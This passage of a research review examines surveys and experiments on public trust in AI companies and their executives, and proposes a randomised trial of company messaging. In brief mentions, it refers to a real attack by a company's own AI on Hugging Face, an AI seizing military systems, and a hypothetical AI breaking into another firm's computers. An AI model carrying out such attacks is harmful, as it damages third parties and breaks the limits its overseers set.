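Prissé and colleagues don't give the top and bottom of the grading scale, but their model indicates how large these differences are. It predicts a grade of about 2.9 for a company with the worst version of every feature and about 7.4 for one with the best combination. A full explanation accounts for about 40 percent of that gap, and reliability for only 3 percent.

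The participants then chose between pairs of companies that were average except for one strength each. They picked the company that fully explained its technology 72 percent of the time, and the company with the most reliable technology 38 percent of the time.

The experiment tested only failures that hurt no one, so it doesn't show that people don't care whether AI works. "Reliability" meant coping with complex conditions, and even the worst company's product did its job in ordinary ones. The experiment covered problems like a household robot that can't climb stairs, but not one that falls on a child.

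The benevolence result is also narrower than it sounds. The best companies listened to their customers, which most businesses have a commercial reason to do, but people who fear losing their jobs to AI, such as truck drivers, may not be customers.

The participants knew only that the company provided an explanation of its technology; they never read one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to examine the explanation and tell them whether to trust the technology. A real explanation might be received less favorably, since technical detail can make readers more worried. No developer could honestly offer a full explanation, because nobody completely understands how large AI models produce their answers. The realistic choice is a selective explanation, which earned about half as many points as a full one.

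The result for standards is more useful to AI companies. Following national rules instead of an internal code added 0.47 points, and following international rules added only another 0.15. People seem to care much more about whether someone outside the company sets the rules than about who does. A code that a company writes for itself, such as Microsoft's, would be the lowest-scoring option in this experiment.

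The experiment presented all these details as facts, so participants who read that a company followed international standards had no reason to wonder whether it was lying. Outside the experiment, people usually learn such things from the company, and a careless company can make the same claim. The results therefore show what people would like an AI company to do, but not whether they believe a company that says it is doing so. Prissé and colleagues found that benevolence added a further 0.40 points when the company also gave full explanations, and took this to mean that people trust a company's words when its actions support them. Their design can't establish that, because it never separated words from actions.

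The participants came from Telegram groups that recruit people for experiments. Their average age was 32, and they probably included a higher share of students than the general population. Americans who have spent years hearing about OpenAI and Tesla may respond differently, especially to a named company.

### Reading about AI breakthroughs

Companies often answer doubts about AI by announcing what it can now do. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested how people respond to such news. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short news items about either AI or other science in the same fields. After each item, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they trusted the advance.

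| Field | AI news | Other science news | Trust in the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | Lower by 0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | Lower by 0.23 |
| Romance | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of love | Lower by 1.22 |

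People trusted the AI advance less in every field, but the gaps were largest where the two advances were least comparable. One comparison set trust in a chatbot companion, which means relying on a product, against trust in research on brain chemistry, which means believing a finding about the body. The gap was much smaller in medicine, where both items described new ways to fight cancer. Some of the apparent distrust of AI may therefore be distrust of products.

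Nikolova and Angrisani didn't measure people's trust in AI before they read the news, so the experiment can't show whether the news raised or lowered that trust. They also didn't ask about the companies behind the advances. The experiment does suggest that AI developers can't rely on the goodwill people have toward science in general.

In the medical case, differences in how well people understood the advance, how useful they thought it was, and how afraid or excited they felt accounted for about 90 percent of the gap in trust. Excitement mattered most and fear hardly at all. But people reported these feelings at the same time as their trust, so they may be a result of trust as much as a cause of it.

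### Explaining the benefits

Sam Altman said on a podcast in August 2026 that the AI industry's leaders had "not done a very good job" of telling the public about AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). Experiments suggest that people do think better of AI when they hear more about its benefits, but that hearing about the risks affects them more.

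In a May 2024 framing experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some read nothing else, while others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, education and public safety. Participants then gave their opinions on seven-point scales.

The article about benefits made people 0.40 points more positive about how AI would affect jobs, health care and other parts of life, while the article about risks made them 0.80 points more negative. Support for further AI development rose by 0.24 points among those who read about benefits and fell by 0.67 among those who read about risks. Reading about risks increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but reading about benefits did not measurably reduce it.

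The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read and so didn't face that test. The two groups of readers may therefore have been more patient than the comparison group, which weakens comparisons with that group. This matters less for the difference between the two articles, since both groups of readers had to pass the test.

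A short message may have very little effect. In an earlier experiment, support for developing AI was 59 percent with a single sentence on how it could improve lives and 58 percent without it. Most people hear executives in clips closer in length to that sentence than to a 400-word article.

#### AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a similar experiment on environmental impact, one of the main objections to data centres. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a paragraph about AI's environmental benefits, a paragraph about its harms, or nothing. The first group read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by far more alongside other measures. The second group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does.

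The paragraphs strongly affected what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's environmental impact at 8.5 on average. The positive paragraph raised this average by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It averaged 41.7 on a similar scale among people who read nothing. The negative paragraph raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive paragraph lowered it by 4.2. The paper's abstract reports this drop as a finding, but the drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Even if the drop was real, people who read about AI's environmental benefits still wanted stricter rules by a wide margin.

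The good news had no measurable effect on people's wider expectations of what AI would do for humanity, whereas the bad news lowered them by 10.5 points. This may be because the positive paragraph was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT by name.

People who read the positive paragraph did lean 11 points further towards buying a thermostat with AI, and said they were more likely to pay for a chatbot. An AI company could therefore gain customers from a positive campaign without persuading anyone that the company needs less supervision.

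Managers also seem to respond more to bad news. In a similar experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, a video about AI displacing workers reduced their plans to adopt it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video about higher productivity had no significant effect on average.

### Wording and messengers

Critics often complain that companies describe AI as if it were a person. Masayoshi Son, for example, has called superintelligence a colleague and a partner. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of language changes people's views in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited seven or eight pages of published articles about AI into two versions with the same facts. For instance, one version said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind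 them".

Before and after reading, the final sample of 815 Americans answered questions on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether it will replace human experts, and how well safety testing works. For 12 of the 13, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions. Changing a few verbs in a press release is unlikely to affect how much people trust a company, though human-like language could still have an effect over years of exposure.

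The content of the articles mattered more. Hou and colleagues gave another group (97 people in the final sample) articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, which is extremely strong evidence of a change. Their answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely.

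That second result could matter for companies such as Anthropic, which warn people about AI and offer testing as part of the remedy, because the warnings may weaken confidence in testing. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the number alone. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after people read the articles, and compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The articles didn't lead readers to blame AI developers more for harm, and it was unclear whether they made readers more afraid of losing control.

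In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, it made little difference whether the paragraph cited a scientist or a news article, but neither source was selling AI. People have more reason to question a company's motives when it praises itself, and Yoon's students did question them.

Warnings about bias can also make AI companies' products less persuasive. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, researchers used ChatGPT to try to correct participants' mistaken beliefs about economic policy. It was 28 percent less persuasive when participants first read a short warning that it was biased against their political party.

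### Optimism about AI and trust in its makers

Most of these experiments measured what people think of AI, and none of the ones on good and bad news measured trust in a company. Opinions of AI are a poor substitute for that measure, because someone can expect AI to cure diseases and still think its makers would hide a dangerous flaw.

Bullock and colleagues surveyed people's trust in AI separately from their trust in its makers. They asked people how much they trusted chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. They also asked how much people trusted AI companies, whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put "safety over profits", and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control every current and future version of it. A person could be enthusiastic about the technology and still answer "no" to the last two questions.

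Optimism about AI and trust in AI companies tend to go together. In the Singapore experiment, people who trusted real uses of AI more also gave the invented companies higher grades, by about 0.35 points for each extra point of trust in the technology on a seven-point scale. This correlation can't show that making people optimistic about AI would make them trust the companies that build it.

Daily users of AI can be optimistic about it without wanting companies left alone. In *Proceed with Caution*, a survey of American voters by the centrist think tank Third Way, 57 percent of daily users expected AI to have a positive impact on society. Only 3 percent said that no regulation was needed, compared with 6 percent of people who didn't use AI. People who want regulation may still trust one developer and want rules for its rivals. But the results do mean that enthusiastic customers haven't concluded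 that companies' own promises are enough.

Some executives and investors make claims for AI that go well beyond what most people accept. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has called AI possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, found that 32 percent of American voters agreed with this statement and 31 percent disagreed. The rest did neither and might be open to persuasion about AI's benefits, but the survey can't show what would persuade them to trust Andreessen or the companies he invests in.

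### Executives' warnings in focus groups

The messages in these experiments came from researchers, scientists or journalists, but Engagious, an American firm that tests messages, used warnings from AI executives. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which lines they like.

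In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants hadn't heard of. Both liberals and conservatives then took catastrophic risk much more seriously, and many were horrified.

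It makes sense that an attack by a company's own AI would persuade people who had dismissed the company's chief executive, since a warning about the future might be only marketing, while an attack that has already happened is harder to explain away. The result also suggests that reassurance may fail, because people who discount an executive's warnings will probably also discount his assurances of safety.

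Engagious also tried an optimistic script, which promised longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, but it did badly. Participants didn't believe many of the claims, and rejected the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. This seems to conflict with the framing experiments, in which good news raised optimism. The size of the promises may explain the difference, since a promise to cut energy use in buildings by 8 percent is easier to believe than a promise to transform the economy. The participants had also just heard the case against AI, or were about to, whereas people in the experiments read only one side.

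#### Why this is weaker than a randomised trial

Engagious can't tell how much of the change between rounds came from the Hugging Face story, because the participants, the news and parts of the script also changed. The second script replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. In a randomised trial, researchers would give the two scripts to similar groups at the same time, so that only the scripts could explain a difference.

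The groups may also have been very small. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. Its focus groups for another project had 12 voters in total, and NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to* (2026) noted that such counts aren't statistically significant. People in a group can also influence one another, so 12 opinions from focus groups provide less evidence than 12 separate interviews.

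Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests either. Its summary presents the best way to argue for safety rules, which would be useful to a group campaigning for them, and political groups buy this kind of research. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation that spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who favour more AI regulation, is starting a $1.1 million project on how to talk to voters about AI. Nothing links Tomorrow Together to the Engagious tests. A campaigning client may still want accurate results, because a message that fails wastes money, but it has less reason to publish results that help its opponents.

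The tests didn't measure trust in companies. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Some liberals in the second round worried that companies would ignore the rules, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

### The missing trial

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read an AI executive's reassurance, warning, apology or safety pledge and then measured their trust in the company. AI companies may have run such experiments privately, since advertisers routinely test messages.

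Research on related questions is easier to find. *AI Apology* (2024) reviews work on apologies by AI systems, such as robots that say sorry after a mistake, which differ from apologies by the companies that make them. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial that shows people videos about technology replacing workers or making them more productive. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered one that asks people to reflect on their economic or cultural identity before they answer questions about AI. Neither trial includes a company statement or lists trust in companies as an outcome.

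The gap is surprising because companies and governments have acted for years as if they knew the answer. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the last four were meant to earn public trust through steps such as public reports on what models can do. A trial could show whether reading about such a pledge makes people trust the company that signed it.

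#### What people would read

An invented company would be best for the main trial, because researchers shouldn't put false words in a real executive's mouth. Everyone would first read the same kind of short, independent report on the company's record. For half of them, the company would be careful and would have delayed a product that failed a safety test. For the other half, it would have released the product anyway. Each person would then get one of five messages at random:

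- *No statement*, for comparison.
- *Reassurance*, in which the chief executive says that the company's AI is safe.
- *Warning*, in which the chief executive says that AI could do enormous harm.
- *Pledge*, in which the company promises to let outsiders test its models.
- *Checked pledge*, which adds an auditor's finding that the careful company kept the promise or that the careless one broke it.

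The trial needs both a careful and a careless company to show whether a message helps people tell the two apart. The checked pledge will probably help most, but it would be useful to know how much of the same benefit comes from an unchecked pledge.

#### What to measure

The main outcome could be measured with the questions Bullock and colleagues used, reworded to ask whether people trust this company, think it puts safety before profit, and think it can control its AI. Separate ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence would show which aspects of trust a message affects. A warning might make a chief executive seem more honest but the company seem less able to control its product, and a single trust score would hide both changes.

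Researchers should also ask how optimistic people are about AI and how much regulation they want, so that a rise in optimism isn't mistaken for a rise in trust. People give up nothing by answering a questionnaire, so the trial should include a decision about money. Wang plans to have people divide $100 among four organisations. In this trial, people could divide a sum between a safety fund run by AI companies and an independent watchdog.

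#### How many people it would take

Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. That would be enough to test whether reassurance raises trust. Testing whether it raises trust more for a careful company than for a careless one takes about four times as many people, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Wang's planned study of 600 people can detect differences of 0.28 standard deviations between groups, but a difference between two such effects would have to be twice as large to be detected.

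The full trial would therefore need about 788 people for each of the ten combinations of company and message, or 7,880 in total. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the last survey, it would have to start with about 10,500. Brodeur and colleagues paid people 75 cents each for a short survey. At that rate, paying participants would cost roughly $8,000 per round before the survey platform's fees, about a thousandth of the price of a 30-second Super Bowl ad.

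#### What happens later

All the experiments described here measured opinions in the same session in which participants received the message. An AI company needs trust that lasts, so researchers should ask the same questions again after a week and after a month, without repeating the message.

At the end of the month, the researchers could tell everyone that the company's AI had broken into another firm's computers. Each participant would then see one of four company responses, chosen at random: a refusal to comment, a denial of responsibility, an apology, or an apology and a halt to sales until the company had fixed the fault. With about 7,880 people still taking part, nearly 2,000 would see each response. This would show whether the older findings on apology and denial apply to AI, and whether people who had heard a confident reassurance a month earlier became angrier than people who had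 heard a warning, which could change the value of both messages.

An invented company has no history, so a second trial should use real ones. Musk would be a good subject because he has said such different things about AI in public. Researchers could show some people his promise of abundance and others his description of an AI seizing military systems, quoting him accurately in both cases. Most participants would already have an opinion of Musk, so the effects would probably be smaller, but these are the people he has to persuade.

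## Surveys of trust in AI companies and their leaders

Pollsters have asked thousands of people how much they trust AI companies, and have repeated some of the questions for years. In the United States, trust mostly didn't grow while executives were giving speeches and signing pledges, though the polls can't isolate the effect of any one message.

### How much people trust AI developers

The Pew Research Center recruits its survey panel at random, so its figures are among the most dependable. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share Pew found in 2024. Confidence did not grow even as the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, though Pew changed the wording of the question about chatbot use.

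The polling firm Morning Consult asks whether people trust AI companies in general to use AI responsibly, and separately whether they trust a particular AI brand to do the right thing (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). Some widely quoted polls cover other subjects. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses that use AI, which could be banks or shops. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers worry, and a worried person may still trust the companies.

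| Subject of the question | Source, date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American companies that develop and use AI | Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 59% had little or no confidence in them to do so responsibly |
| AI companies in general | Laughlin, 6 May 2026, 1,048 adults | Distrust exceeded trust by 14 points |
| Ten AI brands, averaged | Laughlin, April 2026, 700 to 5,000 people per brand | Trust exceeded distrust by 8.5 points |
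| Businesses that use AI | Gallup, 2026 | 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly |
| AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | 52% felt more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |

The two Morning Consult results seem to contradict each other, probably in part because an average of 58 percent of people had no opinion of a given brand. People may also think of a handy product when they hear "Gemini" and of a powerful industry when they hear "AI companies". A company could accurately quote one number and its critics the other.

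Only 12 percent of people in the May poll agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60 percent therefore agreed with neither statement. A third agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", and just 13 percent thought the companies were upfront about them. This is the more worrying result for executives who want to reassure people, because anyone who already believes that companies play down risks has a reason to discount the next reassurance.

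Few Americans think AI companies are on their side, which is roughly what researchers mean by benevolence. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March. Only 5 percent thought organisations representing their interests were driving the development of AI, and 47 percent said this was not the case, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

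### Named executives

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the pollster Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the survey asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and listed nine technology leaders. Majorities distrusted all nine, from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* gives distrust figures of 76 percent for Dario Amodei, 74 percent for Google's Sundar Pichai, and around 70 percent for Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang.

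Amodei, who warns of catastrophe, scored lower than Huang, who dismisses talk of it, but Amodei's score may partly reflect how few people know him rather than a reaction to his warnings. Respondents seem to have had only two options, since the shares who trusted and didn't trust each executive in TechSpot's list add up to 100 percent. Somebody who had never heard of Amodei would probably pick "don't trust". That could be a lot of people, since 73 percent had no opinion of Anthropic in Morning Consult's spring tracking of adults of all ages, while 17 percent trusted it and 9 percent didn't. Obscurity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nadella came first and isn't especially famous.

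People may also judge a company differently from the person who runs it. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible brands in 2026, according to Axios (2026).

Polls that let people say they don't know give milder results. In January 2026, a poll of about 1,800 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 49 percent viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably, 34 percent viewed him favourably, and 18 percent had no opinion. Seven months earlier, the group's *National Survey Results* (2025) had put his unfavourable rating at 74 percent. The gap is much more likely to come from a difference in how the two polls reached people than from a recovery of that size. Trends are worth taking seriously only when the same pollster asks the same question in the same way.

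### Differences by age, income, party and country

Young adults' views of AI have worsened faster than older adults', so the CNBC poll can't represent the whole country. Gallup found that in one year, the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. Brookings reports that students at spring graduation ceremonies booed speakers who praised AI, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Graduations are one of the few settings where anyone can watch an audience react to an optimistic message about AI, though the crowds are not survey samples.

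Trust also differed by income in the May poll. People earning over $100,000 trusted AI companies by a net 11 points, while people earning under $50,000 distrusted them by a net 22. This may be because people judge the companies by who stands to gain from AI, but Laughlin's figures can't confirm that.

In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Between those years, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. An executive who signs a safety accord beside President Trump may therefore gain trust among Republicans and lose it among Democrats, whatever the accord contains.

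Americans are also unusually distrustful by world standards. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in 28 countries. Trust exceeded distrust by 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. In most countries people over 65 trusted it least, but young Americans were nearly as wary as old ones. These figures measure trust in a product. People in different countries may also use the same answer scale differently, so changes over time are more informative than levels. In the year to April 2026, trust rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a trend, and the largest rise was 11 points, in Indonesia. Trust fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

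OpenAI's executives address a global audience, so their messages alone can't explain why trust rose in Indonesia and fell by 6.5 points in Australia. Local news, politics and people's own experience of AI must account for much of the difference.

Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, cites a survey for the European Commission in which 62 percent of Europeans viewed AI at work favourably and 84 percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Neither figure measures trust in AI companies.

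### Trust while the companies were talking

Morning Consult's tracking of ten AI brands is the most detailed record of how Americans' trust has changed. Trust exceeded distrust by 6.2 points in January 2025 and by about 12 points that October, then by only 8.5 points in April 2026. Results from Gallup's question on businesses similarly improved for two years, then fell from 31 to 27 percent in 2026. Pew has asked its question about companies only twice, so its surveys would have missed any rise and fall in between.

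The decline was under way by the end of 2025, before the industry's most prominent messages of 2026. Amodei published his essay on AI's dangers in January, and Anthropic advertised at the Super Bowl in February and restricted its Mythos model in April. These could have prolonged the decline, but they can't have started it. Laughlin points instead to news from late 2025 about layoffs that companies attributed to AI, chatbots' effects on users' mental health, and the spread of fake images and video. That explanation is plausible, but it too rests only on timing.

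Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that Amodei is making matters worse. Airlines learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertising because it makes passengers think about crashes. In the 1980s the American airline Pan Am ran a campaign stressing its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino thinks Anthropic has forgotten this lesson. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Altman said he had thought it was satire.

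The brand figures give this argument little support, at least up to April. Over the previous year, Anthropic's balance of trust improved by 1.4 points, while OpenAI's worsened by 2.2 and that of Musk's xAI by 5.5. These changes are small, and most people had no view of Anthropic to begin with. Google's Gemini gained the most, at 6 points. Paul Argenti, the reputation expert who hopes for better marketing, had told Axios that Google and Microsoft communicate more skilfully than the specialist AI developers. Gemini's rise fits his view, but Google also builds Gemini into products that people already use and like, and the balance for Microsoft's Copilot worsened slightly.

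#### Why a fall doesn't prove that a campaign failed

Suppose 40 percent of people trust a company before one of its AI models causes an accident, and that share would drop to 30 percent if the company said nothing. The company runs a campaign, and the share drops to 35 percent instead. Polls would show a five-point drop, even though trust was five points higher than it would have been without the campaign. Companies also tend to campaign when their reputation is already in trouble, so campaigns and falling trust will often coincide without one causing the other.

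Trust in AI brands rose for most of 2025, but no one can tell from the polls whether executives' promises helped or whether people just found chatbots useful. Separating the two effects would require a randomised experiment.

Some apparent changes in opinion may not be real. In Pew Research Center's June survey (2026), 52 percent felt more concerned than excited about AI, up from 50 percent a year earlier. The survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier survey had a similar margin, the difference between the two has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the 2-point rise could be due to chance. The rise from 37 percent in 2021 is far too large to be explained by chance.

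### Is the distrust general and old?

In his August post, Amodei blamed a distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry whose causes "go back decades" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). If he is right, AI companies inherited most of the distrust they face rather than causing it by what they said.

Some evidence supports this. In another poll that August, Generation Lab asked 18- to 34-year-olds which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, and the most common answer was neither, at 36 percent, according to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026). A Harvard survey, reported in Lichtenberg's *America, meet your alienated youth* (2025), had found young Americans alienated from institutions generally. In Morning Consult's May poll, Americans trusted several institutions even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. Distrust exceeded trust by 14 points for AI companies, compared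 with 18 for large technology companies, 22 for news organisations and 28 for the federal government.

But banks and retailers did better than AI companies in the same poll, so the distrust is not only general. Morning Consult also compares distrust across 198 product categories, counting only people who have heard of each brand, and AI was the tenth most distrusted. On average, 25.5 percent distrusted AI brands, compared with 32.2 percent for tobacco and 25.4 percent for social media.

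Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar gap for scientists when they asked thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 to rate scientists on five-point scales. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with about 3.6 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists. On unintended consequences, AI scientists scored 2.33 in 2025, against 2.99 for climate scientists. Many AI scientists work for universities, so these ratings don't measure trust in companies, but they suggest that something about AI itself makes people wary.

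The age of the distrust is harder to test because these surveys go back only a few years. Pew's figure for distrust of AI companies had already reached 59 percent by 2024, so Amodei is right that most of the distrust came before the warnings of 2026. Some of it is more recent and political. The Annenberg researchers found that ideology explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in views of AI, against 31 percent for climate science, and their lead author, Dror Walter, said AI hadn't become politicised, "at least not yet". Pew found a 12-point gap between the parties the following year.

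### What people say would earn their trust

#### A slower release

Just Capital, which polls Americans about corporate behaviour, surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August 2026 for *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Seventy-two percent supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Fifty-five percent said this would increase their trust in AI models, and 51 percent said it would increase their trust in AI companies.

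Respondents were predicting how they would feel after a slowdown that hadn't happened, and most of those who expected to trust the models more (38 of the 55 percent) expected to trust them only "a little" more. The question also gave them an argument for the slowdown by mentioning more careful evaluation. In a real slowdown they would hear arguments against it too, such as Huang's suspicion that companies calling for one have ulterior motives, or the danger of falling behind China. People who want a pause also have a reason to say it would do good. Among those who opposed one, only 21 percent expected to trust the models more, though 31 percent expected to trust the companies more. To measure the effect, researchers would have to record trust before and after a company slowed down, and compare people who knew about it with similar people who didn't.

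The sample is another reason for caution, because respondents came from an online pool rather than a random draw of the population (a non-probability sample). Just Capital adjusted the results to match the population on characteristics such as education, party and race, but it can't calculate a margin of error. People who answer surveys online may also differ from everyone else in ways the adjustment misses, most obviously in their use of AI. In a similar online survey in April, Just Capital found that 72 percent used AI in their personal lives, whereas Pew had found two months earlier that 49 percent of adults used chatbots. In the April survey, 70 percent expected AI to be good for society within five years, up from 58 percent the previous autumn, while Pew found that only 16 percent expected a positive effect over 20 years. The questions differ, and Pew let people answer "equally positive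 and negative", but differences in who took part may also have contributed to the gaps.

Pew also found that 63 percent of its respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Most Americans would therefore probably like AI companies to slow down, but it is still unknown how much trust the companies would gain by doing so.

Daily users wanted a slowdown at least as much as other people did. Seventy-eight percent supported one, and 72 percent said it would increase their trust in the models. They were also more likely than the public as a whole to call every downside that Just Capital asked about a major problem, including lost jobs and stronger competition from China. These results are encouraging for a company worried about losing its best customers, though survey answers may not predict what people do when a rival releases a better model first.

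#### Regulation and outside testing

Young adults in the CNBC poll mostly wanted someone other than the companies to set the rules. Forty percent chose the federal government and 36 percent an independent expert body, while 8 percent wanted no regulation. Yet Pew found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. A new law might therefore do little for trust unless people believed the regulator was competent.

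People also disagree about who should check AI companies' work. When Just Capital asked who should monitor AI safety, 23 percent chose a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, 18 percent a coalition of AI companies, and 13 percent an international board of industry experts. Another 20 percent weren't sure. Daily users preferred the industry coalition, at 29 percent. These answers don't show whether passing an independent test would make anyone trust a company.

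#### Visible benefits

Amodei's remedy was for AI companies to deliver something like a cure for cancer. In March 2026, Just Capital asked 2,012 adults to rank what they wanted from companies on AI, using a method that made them choose between priorities. The top three were preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data, according to *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*. Using AI for advances in health, education and engineering ranked below these but above limiting disruption to jobs.

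People would welcome a cure, but it might not increase their trust. In Morning Consult's May poll, 30 percent of Americans already agreed that AI companies were helping to advance medical and scientific research, two and a half times the share who called the companies' leaders trustworthy.

#### What companies disclose

Just Capital also checked how many companies tell the public what they are doing about AI. Between March and August 2026, its researchers looked for disclosures on nine issues from 1,002 large American companies, most of which use AI rather than build it. They found no disclosures from 498 companies and disclosures on only one issue from another 244.

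| Issue | Companies that disclosed |
|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 26% |
| A policy that mentions protecting personal data | 23% |
| A policy that mentions human oversight | 14% |
| AI training for employees | 13% |
| A policy that addresses preventing harm | 10% |
| Investment to help communities with AI | 9% |
| A senior executive in charge of AI | 7% |
| Effects of AI on the company's jobs | 5% |
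| A commitment against mass surveillance | 1% |

Companies were most likely to disclose that their board oversees AI, which is not among the public's top three priorities. Technology companies did better than average, but 31 percent of them disclosed nothing. Only Salesforce, which sells business software, covered all nine issues. The review also included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which each missed at least one.

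The standard was deliberately easy to meet. A company earned credit for having a policy that mentioned human oversight, whether or not it followed the policy, so even a perfect score would mostly show that the company had offered reassurance.

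## What filings, lawsuits and share prices show about investors

Just Capital's review covered what companies choose to publish, but securities law requires a company that sells shares to the American public to tell investors what could go wrong, in passages called risk factors. Investors can sue if the company misleads them. Filings and share prices mostly show what investors expect a company to earn, so they may be no better than polls as evidence of trust, even though investors have money at stake when they decide what to believe.

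### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. In its prospectus, which describes the company to buyers, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 pages to risk factors in the prospectus for its offering in June.

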